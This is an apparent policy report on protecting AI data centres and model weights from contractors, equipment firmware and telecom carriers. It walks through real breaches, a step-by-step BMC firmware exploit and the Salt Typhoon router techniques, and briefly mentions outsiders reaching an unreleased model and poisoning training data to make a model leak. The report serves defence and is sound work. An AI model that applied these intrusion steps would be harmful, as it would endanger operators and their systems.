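On the invented campus, the cooling contractor's engineers log in from their own office. An intruder could use a fake invoice to take over an engineer's laptop, copy the password and log in to the chiller controllers. The login would raise no alarm because the account is genuine. The intruder could then raise the temperature or, if the controllers share a network with more valuable systems, move on towards the servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the breach of the US retailer Target, which attackers entered through a heating and air-conditioning vendor.

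A time-limited account breaks this chain at the login. RAND calls the method "just-in-time privileged access" and includes it in the third of five levels for protecting algorithms. The engineer's account normally has no rights. When a chiller needs work, the contractor asks for access, and an employee of the operator checks the request and grants rights to that one controller for, say, two hours, after which they lapse automatically. With twelve such sessions a year, a stolen password is usable for only 24 of 8,760 hours.

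That percentage overstates the protection against a patient attacker. An intruder who controls the engineer's laptop can wait for a session to open and then send commands alongside the engineer's. To prevent this, the operator could lend the contractor a laptop used only for this work, record each session, and configure the controllers to reject dangerous settings, whoever sends them.

### Administrative credentials

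Cloud companies, IT service providers and staffing firms supply people who run the servers. These administrators have the most powerful of the four kinds of access, since they can create accounts, alter logs and reach the baseboard management controllers. An intruder might break into the system a staffing firm uses to manage its workers' logins and reset one administrator's password and second login factor. The intruder could then enter the management network, give the account permission to read stored checkpoints, and start a copy that looks like a routine backup.

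Attackers breached the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds federal employees' records, using credentials stolen from a subcontractor. A state can also gain access without hacking, by training an agent to be a strong job candidate. RAND lists this method as "candidate placement".

Time limits do little here because administrators work all day. A two-person rule for the most dangerous commands is a better control. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing it through cryptography, for example by giving each person part of a secret that is useless without the other part. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian with the draft's highest clearance. The NIST catalogue suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, and warns about the delay when safety requires an immediate response. Shutting down an overheating hall should therefore not require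 a second person's approval.

If two people must approve an action and both get their logins from the same staffing firm, an intruder who controls that firm's login system can supply both approvals. A baseline should require one approver to be the operator's own employee, with credentials that no contractor can reset.

### Data and model access

Some contractors work entirely off site. Labelling firms pay people to write or grade training examples, evaluation firms test models, and analytics firms record how customers use a website. Most of the publicly documented contractor breaches at AI companies involve access held by off-site contractors like these.

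The breach at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier to OpenAI, began with a fraudulent text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). Hackers used it to get into Mixpanel's internal systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 8 or 9 November 2025 (accounts differ) and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset may have contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The hackers did not get chats, passwords, payment details or the keys that customers' software uses to reach the models. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for all suppliers.

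OpenAI's own defences could not protect the data once Mixpanel held it, but OpenAI could have limited the harm by sending less. Mixpanel could probably have counted visits using random identifiers, without names or email addresses. The stolen file would then have been of little use for the phishing that OpenAI warned its customers about.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was breached in 2026. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting applications to AI services. The code was found and removed within hours, but developers typically download the library millions of times a day. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). A second group,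 Lapsus$, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim, and reports that customers' datasets and secret projects were exposed remained unconfirmed in early April.

OpenAI investigated but did not pause its projects with Mercor, according to The Next Web (2026). The breach also exposed data about Mercor's own workers, including biometrics and screenshots of their computers. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions over the exposed data.

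Later that month, outsiders reportedly used information from the Mercor breach to reach an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private chat group, including a worker at an Anthropic contractor, got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. They reportedly guessed its online address from details of Anthropic's past practices revealed in the breach. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* dates Bloomberg's report to 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. The group reportedly still had access then.

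The group could use the model, but nobody has reported that it copied the weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect beyond the vendor's environment, according to Enterprise Security Tech. If this account of events is right, the model was protected partly by keeping its address secret. Requiring a separate permission for each model, tied to a named person and an approved device, would stop a contractor from gaining access just by guessing the address.

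Several AI companies can also depend on one supplier. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) linked incidents at the three companies to a single firm that tests models' security.

The October 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, involved a longer chain of contractors. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that on 6 October Fireworks found someone misusing its internal credentials. Inc. Russia describes a further intrusion on 23 and 24 October, which started at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The exposed data included billing information, datasets and model weights. The weights probably came from models that customers had adapted, since Fireworks mainly offers models that anyone can download. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* reports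 that Fireworks blamed a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models.

Fireworks' customers then had breaches too. At Uber, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driving-licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. Inc. Russia reports that nearly 150,000 drivers were affected. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. Those records contained other credentials that nobody had removed, and the attacker used them to publish a tampered software extension.

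David recommends limiting what each supplier's key can access and which networks it works from, sending suppliers as little data as possible, and practising how to cut a supplier off quickly. The network restriction would stop a thief who used the key from elsewhere, but not one inside Fireworks' systems. Removing the credentials from Cursor's records would have stopped the thief in either case.

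None of these intruders is known to have moved from a contractor's systems into the computing zone of a leading company's data centre. This is only weak reassurance, because a state that had used the same route would have strong reasons to keep quiet, unlike criminals, who tend to reveal themselves by selling or publishing what they take.

### What contractors learn

The unconfirmed reports about Mercor caused alarm partly because a supplier of training data may learn how a company trains its models. The Next Web noted that a training method is harder for competitors to replicate than a dataset.

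For RAND's July 2026 report on protecting such methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco, and listed 44 ways to steal them. Most also apply to weights. Six are specific to methods, and five of those involve watching, listening to or talking with people:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
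- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- getting information from former employees
- elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards the secret

The sixth is to poison training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned.

Several of these methods need very little skill. RAND cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. The workshop's experts thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees.

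RAND's second security level requires model weights to be kept only on servers. No equivalent rule could work for methods, because people have to know a method to use it. Workers at a labelling firm can see from their instructions what the AI company wants the model to learn, and an evaluator who finds a weakness remembers it. Contractors keep this knowledge after the contract ends, even if the company closes their accounts.

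RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know a complete method. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with their own access lists and confidentiality agreements. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments, and at the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive ones. A labelling firm could grade examples without being told which model they are for or how the AI company will use the grades.

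Internal AI tools can undo this separation. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may complete a contractor's line of code with a method from a project the contractor is not allowed to open.

Compartments also slow research, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects. RAND's fifth level even bans remote work on the protected methods, restricts travel and provides living quarters on site. The experts broadly agreed that strong, expensive measures were needed against capable states, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. For most contractors, limiting what they are told is cheaper than imposing such measures.

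### Vetting and the five sensitivity levels

Some contractors need access to sensitive information or systems, so the operator has to decide whom to trust. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical systems. They also assign levels to outside developers.

| Level | What the draft specifies | Obligations on the person |
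|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access; new screening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, as at SenL-1 | As at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Stricter monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with references | Accept two-person approval; give notice of travel |
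| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights; interviews, intensive monitoring and new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. The company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. It screens people again when they change roles or when monitoring turns up a warning sign.

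The intervals suit permanent staff better than contractors. A technician on a three-month job would leave before a second screening, so the operator has to rely almost entirely on the first one and on monitoring. It can monitor what the technician does on its systems, but it usually can't see the contracting firm's personnel records. The NIST catalogue describes such records as especially important, because quarrels with colleagues and other signs of discontent often precede insider crimes. A contract could require the firm to report these problems, but the firm has an incentive not to if it might lose the work as a result.

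Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough against the states that SL5 is meant to stop. A company cannot search intelligence files, and a capable intelligence service can give its agent a clean history. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* contains a later wording of the screening rule that offers two options. Companies could partner with the government and rely on its investigators, which would give the strongest assurance but might require new legislation. Or they could apply the sensitivity levels themselves, ideally with some information from the government.

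Even government vetting misses people. RAND's examples of insiders who spied on the United States include Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, both American intelligence officials with security clearances. Montes spied for ideological reasons and Hanssen for money. Vetting reduces the number of people who might betray the operator, but operators still need escorts and two-person rules for those it misses.

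### Legal limits and nationality

Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits secret checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission, and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Thiergart and colleagues do not resolve whether companies can carry out the monitoring they want in California and Illinois, or how to screen people outside the United States to an equivalent standard.

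US export rules sometimes require companies to consider people's nationality. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

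Some officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models. The argument for a ban is that it is quick to apply and that some governments can pressure citizens abroad through relatives at home. But roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures that Just Security cites, so a ban would exclude many of the people who build the models. It also would not have applied to Montes and Hanssen, who were US citizens.

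US federal discrimination law is a further obstacle. It generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It also restricts them from preferring citizens over certain other groups, such as refugees, when hiring, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. That exception does not cover a voluntary security standard. Asking a staffing firm to send only citizens would not avoid the problem, because the firm is an employer too.

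Just Security recommends screening staff by their contacts and conduct instead. US arms export rules already allow a version of this in some cases, letting firms screen employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, and business or financial ties to them. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would get a closer review, and the few who can move model weights would get the closest review.

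This is fairer than a ban and probably more accurate, but it doesn't remove nationality from the decision. Companies still need individual licences before Chinese nationals can see some controlled technology, and the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse such licences. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep some employees away from certain weapons-related tests. It also hopes that the government will take over the most sensitive checks. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, includes personnel vetting in the help that agencies may offer AI companies. The agencies could then keep the intelligence to themselves and give the company only a recommendation.

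### Inventories and flow-down

An operator can vet or escort only the contractors it knows about. The SL5 draft's list of suppliers follows a control from NIST's guide to supply-chain risk. For each direct supplier, the operator records the contract, what the supplier provides, which system uses it and how critical that system is.

These entries could list the cooling firm as a chiller maintenance provider without mentioning its remote login. An inventory for this purpose also needs to record what kind of access each supplier has, which accounts and keys it holds, what data it keeps, and who can cut off its access at night. Fireworks' customers would have needed that information within hours.

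With flow-down, the operator's contract might require the cooling firm to screen its engineers, use time-limited accounts and report any intrusion within a day, and to put the same terms in its contracts with subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to look into fourth- and fifth-party suppliers, meaning their suppliers' suppliers and the firms that supply those.

Security terms become less reliable with each layer of subcontracting. If each firm passes them on correctly nine times out of ten, they reach a fourth-tier subcontractor, three contracts below the firm that the operator hired, intact about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The operator usually can't sue that subcontractor or inspect its offices, and may not know its name. The Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, CMMC, adds checks on whether such terms are met, but a private operator has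 to arrange its own.

A contract can make a supplier more careful and get the operator an earlier warning, which is valuable if somebody is ready to act on it, but it doesn't stop an attack. States are willing to work through many suppliers, including front companies that would sign any clause. According to RAND, the attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, set up several front companies and attacked five vendors first.

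### Three hard cases

The landlord on the invented campus counts as a contractor, despite never touching a server, because controlling the locks and cameras is a form of physical access. A company that manages the cameras is a contractor for the same reason. In 2021, attackers broke into Verkada, a security-camera company, and viewed video from some of its customers' premises.

If the owner is a pension fund that collects rent and leaves the keys with a managing agent, the agent is the contractor. The fund has no access, but it may still count as adjacent infrastructure if it could end the lease and close the site.

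A freelance evaluator who works alone from home testing an unreleased model is also a contractor, even if the job lasts only a week. Someone who tests a model already on public sale falls outside the definition because they have no more access than any customer. A freelancer has no employer to screen them or secure their laptop, so the operator has to do both. Full vetting could take longer than the job. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during vetting if other controls compensate for the incomplete vetting. For a short test, the operator could have the evaluator work under escort on one of its own machines.

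The number of contracts between the operator and a subcontractor is a poor guide to the subcontractor's access. A factory that makes gaskets for the chillers has no access, even if the operator buys from it directly. Tampered electronic parts are a separate issue. A company that provides remote-support software to the cooling firm's IT supplier may be four contracts away, but whoever controls its software might be able to take over the engineer's laptop. The definition should include this company because it has remote access in practice.

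Mercor ran the LiteLLM library on its systems but may have had no contract with LiteLLM's developers. Flow-down requirements can't bind a supplier that has signed nothing, so the operator has to protect itself by other means, such as fixing the version of each library it uses, checking new versions before installing them, and running libraries where they can't read any credentials. It can also require these measures in its contract with a labelling firm.

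## Equipment makers, components and firmware

An equipment maker can put a data centre at risk without sending anyone to the site, because its products stay there and run its code. That code includes firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls it at the lowest level. Accelerators, network cards and storage controllers all have their own firmware. Supplier staff who visit or log in count as contractors, and the operator can end their access in minutes, but it can't remove the firmware in 5,000 motherboards that quickly.

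Attackers can compromise equipment before it arrives by altering the design, swapping a part at the factory or tampering with it in transit. They can also compromise it later through firmware updates, which makers issue for years and which replace some of the most powerful code in the machine. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant for AI data centres. They also describe the hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured, partly because intense demand has shortened development cycles.

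### An implant, a flaw or an order

An outsider might gain control of the baseboard management controller (BMC) in one of the AI company's servers in three ways. Somebody may have deliberately hidden a function in it (an implant), the programmers may have made a mistake that the outsider discovered (an exploitable flaw), or a government may have ordered the maker to issue a malicious update. The server might behave the same way in all three cases, but the operator could expect different help from the maker. A maker normally wants to fix a flaw, and will probably help to trace an implant that somebody else planted. A maker under government orders may do neither, and the operator cannot rely on its assurances.

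Public evidence of flaws in equipment is plentiful, but there is much less of deliberate backdoors. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors, but they cite no case. The best evidence of state implants concerns the United States. A 2010 internal document from the National Security Agency (NSA), published by journalists in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers, fitting it with surveillance implants and sending it on. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

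Attackers have also altered firmware in machines already in use. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malicious firmware it had found in the management controllers of HP servers. The malware blocked updates while simulating their installation.

The evidence that a government could force an equipment maker to compromise its products comes mostly from the government's legal powers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese manufacturer would have little ground for refusing such an order. There seems to be no public case of a server or accelerator maker carrying one out. The nearest precedent is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that American and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and used it to sell rigged machines to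 other governments, so their control came from ownership rather than legal compulsion.

### One BMC flaw, step by step

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC firmware from the American company AMI, in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-54085 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells firmware protection, but the US government later confirmed that attackers were using the flaw.

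Few data-centre operators buy directly from AMI, but SecurityWeek reported that AMI's controllers are in millions of devices from makers including Nvidia, Dell, HPE and Lenovo. It listed servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as confirmed to have the flaw.

Administrators send commands to a controller through an interface called Redfish. The controller could accept requests without a password if they came from its own server. MegaRAC, AMI's firmware for the controller, identified the source of a request from information that the sender could fake, so an attacker who could reach the controller over a network could pose as the server and create an administrator account. AMI had patched a similar flaw in 2023. Eclypsium couldn't tell whether that fix was incomplete or another change had introduced the new flaw.

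The new account gave the attacker every remote function of the controller. *Lights Out* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that a single BMC login gives control of the server's power and firmware, access to its keyboard and screen, and a virtual USB drive from which to boot it. An attacker could therefore load altered firmware and wait for the server to rejoin a training job, or destroy the server. Eclypsium warned that excessive voltage could physically damage the hardware.

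After finding malware on a server, an operator would normally wipe the disks and reinstall the operating system. That leaves the BMC untouched, because its firmware and accounts are stored separately from the disks. Anything the attacker left there survives and can infect the new system. Installing a clean copy of the firmware through the BMC itself may also fail, as happened with iLOBleed, so the operator may have to rewrite the memory chip directly or replace the board.

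Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes the company's 2019 demonstration that malicious BMC firmware could remain on a cloud server from one customer to the next. An AI company that rents whole servers could therefore receive one whose firmware was compromised during a previous customer's rental.

One compromised controller on a shared management network puts the whole site at risk. Data centres tend to standardise on one hardware configuration, and Eclypsium's *BMC&C Lights Out Forever* pointed out that thousands of devices can then share the same weakness. From one controller, an attacker could send commands to the others on the same network segment and make every server restart endlessly, which the operator could not stop remotely.

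Suppose an attacker disables all 5,000 servers on a site's single management network segment, and ten technicians each need half an hour to repair a server by hand. The repairs would take 250 hours, or more than ten days of work around the clock. If the operator had split the network into 50 isolated segments of 100 servers, and the attacker had reached only one segment, the repairs would take five hours.

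Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers exposed to the internet. It rated the flaw's severity at 10, the maximum, for those controllers and at 9.6 for ones that an attacker could reach only from a neighbouring network. Keeping controllers off the internet thus reduces the number of possible attackers, but hardly limits what a successful one can do. An attacker might first get into the internal network through a contractor's stolen login or a flaw in a firewall. Some controllers also share a network port with their server, so an operator may have connected them to the ordinary network by accident.

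### The record of exploitation

Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published its findings, but warned that writing an exploit would not be difficult. On 25 June 2025 CISA (2025), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, citing "evidence of active exploitation". According to Eclypsium, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, gives a deadline of 16 July 2025 for applying the maker's fixes or stopping use of the product. The deadline bound only federal civilian agencies, so private AI data centres had no legal duty to meet it.

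Attackers have exploited the AMI MegaRAC vulnerability, but the extent is unclear. BeyondMachines' *CISA warns that AMI MegaRAC vulnerability that enables server takeover is actively exploited* noted that nobody had published who was using the flaw, how, or on what scale. No public report seems to connect it to an AI data centre.

Fixing it was slow because AMI sent patches to the server makers, which had to build them into their own updates before customers could install anything. Each installation then required downtime. Even a new server delivered months after the patch may still need it, because new machines usually ship with old firmware. In August 2026, InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) reported new warnings about BMC firmware and the old protocols used to manage it.

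### What the defences can and cannot show

With signed firmware, the maker attaches a digital signature to each release, and the device refuses code that lacks a valid one. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to check signatures with keys built in at the factory, and to reject other firmware even if an attacker fully controls the server. A signature shows who released the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code is safe. The vulnerable MegaRAC releases would have passed the check because they came from AMI itself. A malicious update would also pass if the maker issued it under orders or if an attacker had stolen the signing key.

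Operators can test updates before installing them, as the SL5 draft requires, but testing leaves known flaws unpatched for longer. A baseline could set a short deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting and a longer one for routine updates.

A hardware root of trust is a small, unchangeable component that holds keys and verifies the first piece of firmware before it runs. That firmware then verifies the next piece of code, and so on up to the operating system. No lower layer verifies the root of trust itself. Thiergart and colleagues warn that somebody who can modify a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

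Attestation lets the operator check from another machine which firmware a device started with. The operator's verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs the number and a record of its startup firmware with its own secret key, then sends back the signed record. The verifier compares the record with a list of approved versions. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.

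A valid attestation response shows that a device holding the right key reported approved firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws or that the circuits match the design. An attacker who breaks in after start-up may leave the start-up record unchanged, so Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous verification and logs that reveal tampering. An accelerator's attestation also doesn't cover the baseboard management controller (BMC) beside it, which is covered only if it has its own attestation.

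Under the SL5 draft, operators test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the chips reject unsigned code, block the server from accessing protected memory and produce valid attestations. Testing one chip may be enough to find a design fault that affects all of them, but an implant placed in only some chips is much harder to catch. If 20 chips in a delivery of 10,000 contain an implant, inspecting 100 at random gives only an 18 per cent chance of picking any of the 20, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 1,400. The inspectors would also have to recognise the implant. The draft's methods include X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, which take far more effort per chip than a software check.

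Tamper protection covers the period after the device is made. Seals and sensors detect when somebody opens the device, which can respond by erasing its secrets. Thiergart and colleagues want this protection around the computing cores and memory as well as the key store, because data has to be unencrypted while the chip processes it. An intact seal does not show that the contents had not been compromised before the maker applied it.

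Using two suppliers makes data harder to steal only if a thief must defeat both suppliers' products. For links between sites, the SL5 draft achieves this by putting two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series. If each device had an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a usable backdoor, the chance that both did would be 1 per cent. But if an operator loaded model weights onto accelerators from two makers, a thief would need a backdoor in only one. At the same odds, the chance of exposure would rise from 10 per cent with one maker to 19 per cent with two. The mixed fleet would still be harder for a saboteur to disable completely.

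These figures also hold only if the suppliers are independent. An operator that bought servers from both HPE and Lenovo to spread its risk could have received AMI firmware in both. The inventory therefore has to record the firmware maker as well as the server brand.

None of these defences works well against a maker controlled by a hostile state, since most depend on the maker's keys, designs or honesty. Strict network isolation still helps against hidden functions that need to receive commands or send data, but it won't stop one that destroys the chip on a set date.

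### Asking before the design is fixed

Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to write accelerator security features into their purchase contracts, and to approach chip makers while the architecture is still under discussion. Missing circuits can't be added to a chip after tape-out, when the maker sends the finished design to the factory, so a company has to ask for these features well before it decides whether to switch to SL5.

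The list includes a root of trust, attestation, tamper protection, encryption on the links between accelerators, and memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls. Together these would let data enter and leave the accelerator encrypted, so that an attacker who had taken over the rest of the server could not read the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues find that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. The accelerator's security therefore depends on another chip, often from another company. The makers' threat models also exclude physical attack. This is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about other tenants, but it is a serious gap for an operator worried about foreign agents in the building.

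The remaining gap, which is harder to close, is that an accelerator may check that every operation is authorised without checking what the operations do together. A compromised server could combine permitted operations to leak data, which the draft calls a composition attack. One possible defence is for the accelerator's firmware to accept only approved sequences of operations. The draft cites Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does this and doesn't require users to trust the main processor. Another possible defence is to merge operations into larger programs and verify that none of these can leak data, alone or in combination. Operators could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would complicate their software.

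Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Several companies asking for the same features would have more leverage over chip makers than one company, which is a practical reason to put the list of features in a standard.

### Banning components by country of origin

A ban on components from a hostile state is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone to find a backdoor or prove that the maker is acting under orders. Technical defences are weakest at these tasks. Congress is considering such a ban for data centres on US military land that the Pentagon leases to private developers.

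Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, added a component ban to the House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026), the ban would stop leaseholders from installing or operating equipment containing certain circuit boards, advanced semiconductors, chipsets and other parts that the Pentagon considers risky because of where they are made. *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* (Quesada, 2026) reports that the Printed Circuit Board Association of America praised Mills. The association's members make circuit boards in the United States and would gain from the ban.

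The Army objects that the amendment sets an "unworkable standard" and would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private capital, according to Mother Jones' *Trump’s Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026). The figure is the Army's own forecast, and the Army has an interest as a landlord looking for tenants. But complying would be difficult, because a developer would have to trace every server part before signing a lease. A server contains parts from many factories, and the company that assembles it may not know where each one came from.

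Country of origin is also an imperfect guide to risk. AMI is American, so a ban on Chinese parts would not have kept out the MegaRAC flaw. Crypto AG was Swiss, and the NSA put its implants into equipment that had already left the factory. But these cases don't show that a ban is useless against a Chinese maker acting on orders from the Chinese government. A narrower rule would probably capture most of the benefit. It could bar parts from states of concern if they run code, hold keys or connect to the management network, and leave simple parts to ordinary inspection.

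The same committee's bill would also ban Chinese-made optical fibre for the Pentagon and its contractors, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*. Fibre has no firmware, so the argument for the ban must be more about dependence on a rival's factories than about hidden code.

The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026, largely along party lines (Picon, 2026, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*). The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved its own version. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) said that the final bill was still to be negotiated and that its future was uncertain. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December, so the Mills amendment is not yet binding. The amendment will lapse if Congress does not pass a defence bill before the new members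 take their seats in January.

The Army has meanwhile continued to seek developers, inviting proposals on 19 November for power plants at nine bases, with data centres optional. Proposals are due by 18 January 2027. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026) advises bidders to consider supply-chain restrictions, though they may have to submit proposals before knowing whether the ban will apply.

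The Federal Communications Commission's list of barred equipment, known as the Covered List, already has legal force. It began with named companies, including the Chinese telecommunications makers Huawei and ZTE and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Since a 2022 order, the commission has refused to approve new equipment on the list for sale in the United States. In October 2025 it voted to extend the refusal to devices containing certain components from listed companies, and in December it added all foreign-made drones to the list.

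In a data centre, the list matters more for network equipment and the landlord's cameras than for accelerators. Refusing new approvals doesn't oblige a private operator to remove equipment it already uses. Because the commission keeps changing the list, a baseline should require buyers to check the current version before each purchase and to plan to replace any listed equipment still connected to the site.

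## Communications between sites and through telephone and internet carriers

Even a data centre full of trustworthy equipment has to send data through other companies' cables and routers. Two carriers bring fibre to the invented campus, and somebody inside either carrier's network could copy, divert, alter, forge or block the traffic that passes through it.

### Four links

Sites that train a model together exchange updates to its weights and sometimes whole checkpoints. The link to customers carries questions and answers, and often documents, since some of the models Guo and Tomlinson describe fetch material from a company's own files before replying. Administrators working elsewhere send passwords and commands to the management network. Employees discuss all of this by phone, text and email.

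The table shows what an attacker could gain on each link if nobody encrypted it.

| Link | Eavesdropper | Hijacker | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site to site during training | Weights and checkpoints | False updates that damage the model | A stalled training run |
| Site to customers | Customers' secrets; answers on which to train an imitation | Altered answers; stolen access keys | An outage for customers |
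| Administrators to the management network | Passwords and a map of the servers | Control of the servers | Administrators locked out in an emergency |
| Staff calls and messages | Training methods, travel plans, who works with whom | Login codes sent by text; impersonation | No quick way to call people in |

Hijacking the administrators' link gives an attacker the most power, although that link carries the least data. Limits on traffic volume don't protect it, because a stolen password is only a few bytes long.

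Encryption hides the contents of a message and, if it includes an authenticity check, lets the receiver reject forgeries. It doesn't prevent sabotage or hide the amount and timing of the traffic. If two sites training a model together exchange a burst of about the same size every few seconds, someone measuring the traffic could estimate the model's size and notice when the training run stops. In 2025 Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, which uses the size and timing of packets to guess the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation. Operators can obscure these patterns by padding the traffic, which uses more bandwidth.

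### The Salt Typhoon campaign

The best-documented state intrusion into carriers is the campaign by Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers backed by the Chinese government. US agencies began investigating in late spring 2024, according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*, and the public learned of the campaign that autumn.

The operations had started years earlier. The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from twelve other countries co-signed. It dates the operations to at least 2021 and links them to three Chinese companies that serve the army and the Ministry of State Security. Defense One (2025) reported that Brett Leatherman of the FBI dated them to at least 2019. The dates may differ because the activity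 covered by the advisory only partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon.

US officials said the Salt Typhoon hackers targeted nine American telecommunications companies, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. SiliconANGLE (2025) later put the number at more than 200 US companies, and SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) named Viasat, Charter and Windstream among the victims. It isn't clear how far the intruders got at most of the other companies.

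Most of the hackers' methods were ordinary. The agencies had seen no zero-days (flaws the maker doesn't yet know about), and one of the Cisco flaws on their list dates from 2018. After getting into a carrier's router, the hackers would add their own internet address to the list of those allowed to connect and open an extra port for encrypted logins. In some cases they used mirroring, a maintenance feature, to copy passing traffic. They also built tunnels that could carry data away and make their commands look local in the router's logs. From there they moved through trusted connections to other carriers or to a carrier's customers. The agencies say there is still a critical gap in what investigators know about how the hackers first got in.

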